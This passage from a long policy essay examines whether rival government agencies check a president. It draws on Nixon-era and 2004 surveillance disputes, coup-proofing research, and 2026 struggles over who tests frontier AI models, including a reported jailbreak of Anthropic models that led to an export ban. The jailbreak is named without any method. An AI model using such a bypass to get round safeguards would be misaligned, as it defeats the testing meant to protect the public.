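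On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk, and the NSA stopped a week later. The Justice Department and the NSA immediately began looking for another way to authorise it, according to an NSA inspector general's draft quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). In July the secret court that oversees foreign surveillance approved the collection, and the NSA resumed it under a judge's order instead of the president's alone. The warrantless interception of calls and emails, which had not been the main issue in March, continued on Bush's authority until 2007. The *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

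The threat to resign was the weakest grade of check, since it only gave Bush more to lose by acting. It still achieved more than Taft's forty-page memo on the Geneva Conventions had, partly because so many officials made the threat at once. Goldsmith's analysis had given them the same reason to refuse, and Bush could not easily replace them all without the public noticing.

### Turf, blame and law

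Protecting the FBI's territory was probably not Hoover's main reason for resisting in 1970, though historians often explain it that way. The explanation fits his opposition to a permanent interagency committee and to any wider role for military intelligence. It also fits his decision that spring to break off formal contact with the CIA because it would not name an FBI agent who had passed it information. But his footnote on electronic surveillance said the FBI would not object if other agencies got the attorney general's permission and did the work themselves.

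Hoover's assistant, William Sullivan, remembered a simpler reason. Hoover had approved such operations for years, but he thought the chance of being caught was growing and was willing to continue if someone above him approved. He had reached the compulsory retirement age in 1965 and needed the president to keep him on each year, so a scandal could have ended his career. Hoover did point out in a footnote that opening mail was illegal, but he also warned there that the press would probably find out.

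Hoover's territorial quarrels may even have helped to produce the Huston Plan. When he broke off contact with the CIA, he gave Huston an argument for putting domestic intelligence under a committee with a White House member. The other agencies wanted the FBI's help, so they sided with the White House against him. Rivalry therefore favoured more presidential control, and the plan was stopped because it might become public.

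The officials in 2004 had no competing mission to protect. Mueller's FBI received leads from the NSA's programme and stood to lose them if the programme ended, although some agents could not say how much the leads contributed. Self-interest may still have played a part, since an official who certifies an illegal programme could face prosecution or disgrace. But the Justice Department had certified the programme for more than two years, and it objected only after its lawyers' reading of the law changed.

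Neither motive depends on competition between agencies, but the two led officials to ask for different things. Hoover wanted a superior to take responsibility, so a president could have satisfied him by signing his name. The lawyers in 2004 wanted a legal basis they could defend, which Bush could not supply just by signing again. A legal objection is therefore harder for a president to overcome, but it can end once somebody finds a better statute or a willing court.

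### How agencies shape executive orders

Famous confrontations are poor evidence of how agencies usually respond to presidents. The best systematic evidence comes from political scientist Andrew Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order* (2021). He studied more than 500 executive orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 others that officials negotiated but presidents never issued, according to Bowdoin College, where he teaches.

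Departments and agencies write many of the executive orders that presidents appear to issue alone. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* summarises findings that the president's own staff drove only about 20% of orders, while departments and agencies largely wrote more than 40%, with little presidential involvement. The remaining orders, a little under 40%, came from some mixture of the two. Agencies can object to drafts because the president's budget office circulates them for comment, a process called central clearance. A Cato Institute review describes the resulting back-and-forth as part of how an order reaches, or fails to reach, the president's desk.

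These figures show that agencies have a lot of influence, but that influence does not always limit the president. A department that drafts an order may be giving the president exactly what he wants and saving his staff the work. Rudalevige expects presidents to leave more of the drafting to agencies that are loyal to them, so some of the 40% probably reflects agreement. The unissued orders are better evidence of resistance, and he found that agencies sometimes delayed or prevented action a president wanted. However, the 200 unissued orders out of 700 do not show how often agencies block orders, because Rudalevige chose the issued and unissued orders separately, and some drafts were presumably dropped because circumstances changed or the president lost interest.

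His sample also leaves out secret orders, which matter most here. Roosevelt created Hopkins's agency by executive order, but Huston's instructions, Reagan's approval of the arms sales and Bush's surveillance authorisations were all secret and skipped central clearance. Mitchell learned of the Huston Plan only after Nixon had approved it. A president who wanted to misuse a classified AI project would probably use a similar secret order, and the agencies most likely to object might never see a draft.

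Neustadt's account of when commands work suggests one disadvantage of secrecy for a president. He thought officials were most likely to obey when an order was public and clear, when they were sure it came from the president himself, and when they had the means to carry it out and accepted his right to give it. A secret order passed on by an aide may leave doubt about who gave it. Hoover used that doubt when he asked for a clear instruction from above.

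### Cases nobody hears about

All four cases reached the historical record, three of them through leaks or scandals, so they are a biased sample. Cases that become public are mostly ones in which something went wrong for someone involved. Nobody has much reason to reveal that an agency quietly talked a president out of an improper order, and a president who successfully bypasses an agency has good reason to hide it, as do his staff.

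The Church Committee had unusual access to secret files and found examples of both kinds. Mitchell testified that he had turned down individual parts of the Huston Plan when people suggested them to him before July 1970. In 1967 the NSA's director and his deputy spent two and a half hours persuading Hoover to resume operations they wanted. Within days he changed his mind and said he would help only if the president or the attorney general ordered it. The deputy was unwilling to ask either of them, and the matter ended there. Without the committee's investigation, historians might have known nothing of these refusals.

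Other secrets lasted much longer. The CIA opened mail for twenty years, and attorneys general and presidents apparently knew little about it for much of that time. Bush's surveillance programme ran for four years before the press described it, and the officials who nearly resigned over it in March 2004 kept the reason to themselves. If Bush had refused to change anything and they had stayed, the dispute might still be classified. Nobody knows whether hidden refusals outnumber hidden successes, so these cases can show how resistance works but not how often a president should expect it.

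## Evidence from other countries: rival security services and the rulers who keep them

Coups are much harder to hide than refused orders, so researchers studying other countries have far more cases to count. Many rulers keep two armies, or several intelligence agencies that spy on each other. Political scientists have compared these rulers with others to estimate how rivalry affects the ruler.

### Why rulers build a second army

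In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) asked how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had become so hard to overthrow. Arab states had 55 attempted coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein became Iraq's president in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

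Coup-proofing is Quinlivan's term for what a regime does to prevent a military coup. The three governments he studied, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria, gave the posts that would matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect. Each built a parallel army and had several security agencies with overlapping jurisdiction, which watched the soldiers and one another and reported separately to the leadership. The governments also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and they funded all of these measures.

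Rulers need a second army partly because the group they trust is too small to fill a large one. Asad's sect, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Quinlivan calculated, there would have been 13.7 of them for every thousand Syrians. The United States has a little over two police officers per thousand people, and Northern Ireland needed about 20 security personnel per thousand during its conflict. The Alawites could therefore just about police the country, but could not also fill a large army. A ruler who wants a large army has to admit people he does not trust, and he then needs a smaller force that he does trust to protect him from it.

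A parallel army needs real weapons, a chain of command outside the defence ministry and bases close enough to fight disloyal troops before they reach the centre of government, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. The Saudis put their regular army near the borders and the National Guard's main garrisons between it and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single large brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. Even when Saddam committed it to the battle for Khorramshahr, one of its units went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

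Coup plotters need every force near the capital to join them or stand aside, but the ruler may need only one loyal force that is strong enough to fight.

### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has done the most detailed statistical work on counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combined new data on security forces with sixteen case studies. Her full dataset, described in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She measures counterbalancing by looking for armed bodies outside the regular military's chain of command, such as presidential guards, secret police and militias.

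She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had these counterweights, but that they did not face fewer attempts. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, so lowering those odds matters a great deal to a ruler.

Scholars had usually expected counterbalancing to work by making plots hard to organise. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, for example, predicted that it would make it harder for soldiers to coordinate. Officers in separate forces rarely meet, and they may attract suspicion if they do. De Bruin found that the threat of resistance mattered more. Members of a ruler's guard have a reason to fight for him because a new ruler might disband them. In the sixteen coup attempts she examined, of which twelve failed, this threat was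 much more prominent than poor coordination. The divide-and-rule model, in which rivals fail to combine against a ruler, therefore explains only part of his safety.

Guards may also save a ruler by keeping plotters from capturing him. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. Capture was less likely if the leader had already created a presidential guard.

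New forces seem to provoke coups before they help to defeat them. Creating one raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, which De Bruin attributes to resentment within the military in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). When she separated the forces by type, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. There may be too few cases to detect an effect, so this does not show that guards are safe to create. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita built up a militia in Mali, and soldiers overthrew both men in the 1960s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and were not overthrown.

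Counterweights can also make a coup bloodier. De Bruin found that few coup attempts lead to civil war, but the risk is higher if an armed counterweight exists. For example, she compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

Other researchers are less convinced that rulers gain much. Gutmann wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examined the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that coups became rarer, but that rulers who had extended their time in power still ran a high risk of eventually falling to one. How well counterbalancing works may depend on who is plotting. In the same region, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that it worked better against senior officers, while social spending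 did more to prevent coups by lower-ranking combat officers.

### Threatened rulers divide their forces

A ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a rival force, and he is also more likely to face an attempt whether or not he creates one. Researchers may therefore blame the new force for an attempt that would have happened anyway. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out.

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) scores 167 states from 1960 to 2000 on the weakness of their civil society, the weakness of their government's legitimacy and whether they had had a successful coup in the past ten years. Coups and coup attempts were much more common at higher scores. The quarter of country-years with the lowest scores had seven, or one for every 195 country-years, while the highest quarter had 198, or about one for every seven.

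They then tested whether coup risk predicted counterbalancing in 124 countries from 1966 to 1986. Their index of counterbalancing combined the number of military and paramilitary organisations with the size of the paramilitaries relative to all armed forces. After controlling for wealth, military rule, domestic unrest and several other factors, they found that each extra point of coup risk was associated with about 0.3 more points on this index. A country four points higher in risk would score about 1.2 points higher on counterbalancing, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. The relationship is moderate and in the direction De Bruin's critics would expect.

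This weakens her finding about attempts more than her finding about success. If rulers divide their forces when they are in danger, those with divided forces should lose more often, but they lose less often. Another possible explanation is that officers angered by a new militia might launch hasty coups that would have failed even without the militia's opposition.

Bohmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2015), in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, found that between 1976 and 2005 rulers divided their forces partly because they learned from other states and copied them, as well as because of danger at home. The states they copied had institutions or histories of coups similar to their own, so leaders in danger were probably copying other leaders in danger. This makes the copying less useful for separating cause from effect than it would be if leaders had chosen which states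 to copy at random.

### Secret police and the people they watch

Sheena Greitens, another political scientist, studied how rival agencies affect the public. Her project *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013) and her book *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) compare three anticommunist dictatorships of the Cold War, in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. She argues that a dictator has to choose between guarding against a coup and guarding against the public. Several competing agencies, staffed from a narrow group he trusts, protect him better against a coup. A unified service that recruits widely is better at finding out what ordinary people are planning, because its officers share information and know the communities they watch. A dictator who fears his colleagues more than his citizens will therefore accept worse information about the citizens.

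In her account, that choice harms citizens. Agencies that hoard information find it harder to tell organised opponents from bystanders, so they hurt more people, and each agency may use violence to outdo its rivals. State violence in Taiwan fell after the government brought its competing agencies under central coordination in the 1950s. Ferdinand Marcos moved the Philippines towards a more fragmented system, and violence there grew.

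Three countries are a small sample, and fear might lead a dictator both to divide his agencies and to kill more people. Mehrl and Choulis (2023) note in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* that recent studies of security institutions give only mixed support to a link between secret police and state violence, though the Gestapo and Stalin's NKVD make one seem obvious. De Bruin also said, in an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that counterbalancing can create incentives to repress civilians.

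Quinlivan and Greitens describe information about different people, which is why Quinlivan can say that rival agencies inform the ruler and Greitens can say that they leave him ignorant. An agency gains by telling the ruler that a general is disloyal or that a competitor has failed, but it gains much less by giving competitors its files on a student movement. American agencies behaved similarly in 1970, when they hid surveillance programmes from each other and so also from Nixon's aides.

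### When the ruler is the one seizing power

Studies of counterbalancing mostly measure whether a ruler is safe from his subordinates. People who worry about a president misusing a national AI project want to know whether the public would be safe from him. A force that protects a ruler well could make the public less safe. Under Asad, Syria went from frequent coups to decades without a successful one, but this did not protect Syrians from him.

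Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions of a coup that earlier researchers had used. In most of them, the target is the government or its chief executive. One, by Moreno and colleagues, also counts an executive's own use or threat of military force. If a president closed the legislature with the army's help, a dataset based on the usual definitions would record no coup that year.

Peru has had two well-known cases of a president trying to close Congress, which political scientists call a self-coup. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the support of the armed forces and the police. In December 2022 Pedro Castillo announced that he was doing the same, but the armed forces and police refused in a joint statement. Congress removed him that day, and his own police escort detained him. Peru had much the same set of forces both times, so divisions among them cannot explain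 why only Fujimori succeeded. The forces that refused Castillo also acted together, not as rivals. Popularity probably explains more. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's move, while Castillo was unpopular and Congress was already preparing to vote on his removal.

South Korea offers better evidence that having several agencies can matter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the civilian intelligence service, later testified that Yoon had told him to help the military's counterintelligence command, and that its commander had then given him a list of people to track down. Hong did not help, and within days he told lawmakers what he had been asked to do. Yoon denied ordering arrests. Because the counterintelligence command was already involved, Hong's refusal was useful mainly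 because he made the request known. Martial law ended after about six hours, when lawmakers who had got into the building, some of them past soldiers reluctant to use force, voted to end it.

In January 2025, the security service of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol stopped investigators and police from arresting him under a court warrant. When they tried again twelve days later, most of his guards stood aside. The separation between guards and police helped both sides, because Yoon had his own force to resist the arrest and the investigators had police whom the guards did not command.

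These cases cannot show whether divided forces refuse orders more often than unified ones. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides data that might help. Its dataset overlaps with De Bruin's for about four decades, so researchers could combine the two to test whether soldiers and police disobey more often where rulers keep counterweights. But a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd faces a different choice from an intelligence officer who receives a secret and legally doubtful request. A national AI project would more often present officials with the second kind of choice.

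### How much applies to the United States

The United States is close to the safe end of Belkin and Schofer's scale. It averaged −3.72 between 1960 and 2000, when the average country scored about zero, and it had no coups or coup attempts. They argue that leaders of such states don't need to coup-proof at all. In her interview, De Bruin pointed to the American military's norm of staying out of politics. Estimates of how counterweights affect coups are therefore weak evidence about a country where soldiers have not tried to overthrow the president.

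Simply counting organisations could also mislead. The United States has several armed services and many federal police and intelligence agencies, but Congress and successive presidents created them for many reasons, most of them unrelated to protecting a president from other agencies. If a president did create agencies because he expected the existing ones to resist, as Howell suggested, a researcher would face the same problem of reverse causation as De Bruin.

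Most of the agencies that would compete over an AI project are also civilian or do mainly technical work. A presidential guard fights plotters because it could lose its position if the president fell. The Energy Department could lose an AI mission to the Pentagon while the president stayed in office, so its leaders would have a reason to please him. The closest American equivalent of a parallel army would be a small White House unit with its own model and computers. Like the Republican Guard, it would not need to be larger than the regular organisations.

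Presidents may have less reason than dictators to create rival agencies on purpose. Quinlivan found that coup-proofing reduces a country's military power, because the regime diverts resources to its own protection. Saddam and Asad accepted weaker militaries because a coup could have killed them. An American president who split a national AI project between competing agencies might also end up with weaker models, and would not gain protection from a coup by doing so.

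## The 2026 disputes over who tests frontier models

By the spring of 2026, Trump already had several rival agencies for AI, so he did not have to create them. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House all wanted a say in how the government tests frontier models before companies release them. Testers learn early what a model can do, and their findings may give the government a reason to hold the model back. A national AI project would also need testers, so these disputes give some idea of how agencies might behave inside one. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom were probably on the losing side.

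### A director who lasted four days

CAISI began in November 2023, under Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead it. He was gone after four days, according to Transformer.

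Accounts differ over who removed Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports Commerce's account that the department decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that White House officials acted when they realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

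Both versions may be true, since Commerce could have announced a decision that White House officials had made. Lutnick could have refused to let Burns go, which would have forced the White House to act openly, but nobody has reported that he tried. He replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This account comes from a senior Commerce official quoted by The Information, whose story is the basis of Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If it is right, the department voluntarily gave up part of its control over CAISI.

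In May CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times article. CAISI kept testing models. The officials may have objected only to the publicity, or they may not have wanted companies to think the government had decided who would do the testing. That was still undecided, and one proposal was to build an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

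### The June order

Trump dropped one draft of the executive order and signed a reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It asks AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models.

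Three days later he signed the White House directive on national security uses of AI, which has its own instructions on testing. The table shows how the two documents divide the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is a different body from CAISI.

| Task | Who leads | Who advises or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Design classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the voluntary scheme | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Chief of staff (through the cyber director), science adviser, Commerce |
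| Decide which models the scheme covers | NSA director | Cyber director, science adviser, CISA, Pentagon |
| Run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | Cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Write methods for testing AI used in national security | Pentagon (through the NSA), Director of National Intelligence | Science adviser, cyber director |

Commerce appears once, as a department that the others must consult through CAISI's parent institute. Trump addressed the White House directive to fifteen other officials but not to the commerce secretary. The Director of National Intelligence got a share in writing the test methods, but neither document gave him an evaluation centre.

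Trump spread the testing of frontier models among more agencies than before, without giving any of them the power to refuse him. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, but Trump gave him that power by executive order and can take it back the same way. Companies have more freedom than the agencies because they can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out.

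Congress also has some leverage, because Trump provided no new money for any of this. The clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them and decide which to patch first. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Treasury was a surprising choice to run a clearinghouse for software flaws, since CISA already does similar work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been among the first in the administration to raise concerns about Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, and had helped get the order finished. Trump could reward him with a new mission because no statute assigned the job to anyone else.

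### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Some officials resented this. They thought Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross was using the order to gain influence. The Hindustan Times article attributes all of this to unnamed people.

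CAISI's public defenders came from outside the executive branch. OpenAI called for giving it more money and responsibilities. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep its role alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, so he evidently thought the decision was no longer Lutnick's. According to ABC News, CAISI was still not publishing in November.

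Publication was the only check CAISI had, since nobody has to follow its advice, and it may have been a weak check on a president. Both evaluations that Budd cites are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the later one came out on 1 May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's parent institute had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, but that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results. Publicly criticising an American model that the president wanted to use would have been much bolder than reporting on DeepSeek. The halt removed one way officials might have given such a warning, but there is no evidence that they had one to give.

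### The ban on Mythos and Fable

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, warned the administration in June about a "jailbreak", a way to get around the safeguards in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, but it relies heavily on one unnamed US official.

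On 12 June Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. Amodei read the letter that night and realised he would have to take the models offline. He called Lutnick back, and Lutnick said that this was the goal.

Ten days earlier, Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the disclaimer covered only what agencies could do under one part of his order, so Commerce kept its existing power over exports. Because the agencies' jurisdictions overlapped, Trump could now choose case by case between a voluntary scheme led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and a compulsory power at Commerce, and no one else gained a veto.

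Lutnick could probably have withheld more than any other official, because Commerce runs export licensing and he signed the letter. Signing it helped him a lot. He had once been out of favour for going off message in television interviews, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). After the letter, a senior official praised him for solving a problem rather than being one, and within days he stood beside Trump at a G7 press conference. A cabinet secretary who competes for the president's favour has good reason to sign such a letter.

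CAISI's staff had more influence over how the ban ended than over how it began. They seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the tests had little effect. After the ban began, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic had to make more. Agency heads gradually approved the fixes, and the models returned on 1 July.

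For those three weeks, CAISI and the NSA looked like complementary agencies whose approval Anthropic needed. But they were holding up a company, not Trump, who had told Lutnick to impose the ban. Nobody knows whether their objections would have mattered if he had wanted the models back sooner. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were meanwhile pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

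Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the ban depended a good deal on who complained about Anthropic and whom they called. The ban also made the voluntary testing scheme look less voluntary, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its products for nearly three weeks may not feel free to decline a test. In early July, OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-5.6, while it held daily technical discussions about the release.

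### Factions in the White House

The June order was a victory for both Bessent and Cairncross, who had pushed for more testing and for security to count for more in the evaluation of models. By the middle of the month they were fighting each other. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to unnamed sources in Axios. Trump's order had made a clash likely by putting Bessent in charge of the clearinghouse, telling him to consult Cairncross, and giving both of them a part in designing the tests.

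David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been one of the main architects of Trump's AI policy, was on the other side. He warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. But Sacks had given up his daily role earlier in the year, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. That left Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, to argue their case inside the White House.

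The administration denies that there was a contest. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said in June that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda and that "The entire administration is working closely together." When Axios asked about Cairncross's clash with Bessent, she said the two men were working closely together too. A spokeswoman would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the people who described the quarrels were anonymous and also had reasons to shape the story. The June documents fit either account, because a long list of agencies could be a plan for cooperation or a compromise between rivals.

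### The Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned in July after about three months at CAISI, becoming the second leader it had lost since April. A Commerce spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, would also serve as acting director. With such high turnover and an acting director who had another job, CAISI would find it hard to resist pressure from anyone.

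On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office

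Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force answers to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to produce a report.

This list includes nobody from Commerce. It also omits Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Trump had made reviewers of the government's test methods only four months earlier. A president can therefore replace White House aides as easily as agencies. Trump could choose a new coordinator for AI policy without taking anything away from Cairncross or persuading him to step aside.

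Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force has no statutory authority of its own, so it is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This makes the members' own agencies important. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies, and Trump has been free to dismiss its commissioners since the ruling in *Slaughter*.

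Later in October, the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story in The Information that Reuters repeated. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described to ABC News in November may be the same plan or a looser version of it.

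People outside the government disagree about whether the change is good for CAISI. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an office that reports to the president's staff may well get more attention for its advice but is also less able to publish something the staff would rather keep quiet.

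The White House has since taken a larger public role in AI safety. Members of the task force met the signatories of the September accord on 3 December. Afterwards, according to CNA, the White House repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. That view may be correct, but CAISI no longer publishes assessments that outsiders could compare it with.

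### Did the rivals limit Trump or help him?

One reading of these events is that officials competed for influence with Trump and that authority moved to the White House as a result. Commerce lost control over CAISI's leadership, its announcements, its reports and finally some of its staff. Kratsios and Cairncross gained the right to review test methods, and the new task force answers to Trump and Wiles. There are no reports of an agency refusing a White House request.

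This reading needs two qualifications. First, the NSA and the Treasury also gained power over testing, so part of the shift was from a civilian testing office to agencies concerned with security and finance. Second, the president does not always control what his staff do in his name. Trump signed the June documents, announced the task force and, according to one unnamed official, ordered the action against Anthropic. The removal of Burns, the deleted announcement and the halt to publication can be traced only to "the White House" or to Cairncross and unnamed colleagues. Trump may have wanted all three, or he may not have known about some of them, as Reagan may not have known that his staff were sending money to the contras.

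Trump's subordinates may instead have changed his mind. He began his second term by ordering officials to end Biden's rules on advanced AI. By June 2026 he had moved to a "more cautious, custodial stance" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Bessent raised the alarm about Mythos, Wiles took his concerns seriously, and Cairncross pushed for more attention to security. Sacks advised against too much testing and seems to have lost the argument.

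If this is what happened, it shows that officials can influence a president, not that they can limit him. Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross persuaded Trump, who could have ignored them. None of them is known to have threatened to resign, withheld a signature or gone to Congress. Their victory was also incomplete, because Trump kept the scheme voluntary and disclaimed licensing, as Sacks presumably wanted. Rivalry may have improved the decision by bringing Trump arguments that Sacks would not have made, but Katyal's critics would expect a president to get that benefit from competing advisers.

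The two readings are compatible. Officials may have changed what Trump wanted while also making it easier for him to get it.

The 2026 disputes don't show how agencies would respond to an order they thought illegal. Officials were arguing about who should test models and how strictly, and nobody has reported that any of them believed the president was asking them to break the law. Comey and Goldsmith's legal objection in 2004 gave them a reason to refuse that a dispute over jurisdiction does not. The events of 2026 are better evidence of what happens before such an order. By the end of the year, the office most likely to notice a problem with a frontier model had no permanent head, no public reports and a growing number of ties to the president's staff.

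### Congress after the midterms

Congress may soon be better able to find out what CAISI knows. In November the Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January they can issue subpoenas, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their links with the White House. They could demand CAISI's unpublished assessments and question its staff under oath.

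Moving those staff to the White House would make this harder. Presidents have stronger legal grounds for keeping their own advisers' communications secret than for withholding a department's test results. The move would give Trump more control over what Congress learns, even if the officials who planned it wanted only better coordination.

Congress has its own rivalries. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Several committees with a claim to AI might investigate more than a single committee would, or each might leave the difficult work to the others.

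Lawmakers could also write CAISI into law. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would define its functions, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of its parent institute. Some members have discussed putting it in the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, according to Transformer. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or ignore, but it would not stop a president from replacing its director or rejecting its advice. To do that, Congress would have to require agencies to get CAISI's consent before using a model, or at least require CAISI to send its findings to Congress. Trump could veto either requirement, and the Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majority needed in both chambers to override him.

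## The Pentagon, the NSA and the Energy Department: who holds models and computers

A national AI project needs models, chips to run them on, secret data, skilled staff and money, as well as people to test the models. An agency that holds one of these can limit a president only if he can't get it elsewhere. The table lists the main holders, the legal basis of their control and the alternative sources.

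| Resource | Main holders | Legal basis | Could someone else supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | AI companies | Private property, licensed by contract | Yes, another company; no agency has announced its own |
| Large-scale computing | AI and cloud companies; Energy Department laboratories | Private property; federal property | Mostly other companies |
| Nuclear weapons data | Energy Department; some at the Pentagon | Atomic Energy Act | Only in part |
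| Intercepted communications | NSA | Executive Order 12333; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Only in part, from the FBI and CIA |
| Skilled staff | Companies, laboratory contractors, NSA | Employment contracts; civil service and military law | Slowly |
| Money | Each department | Its own appropriations | Not without Congress, apart from limited transfers |

The companies own the models, and in 2026 one of them refused the Pentagon's terms.

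### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the terms. Agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

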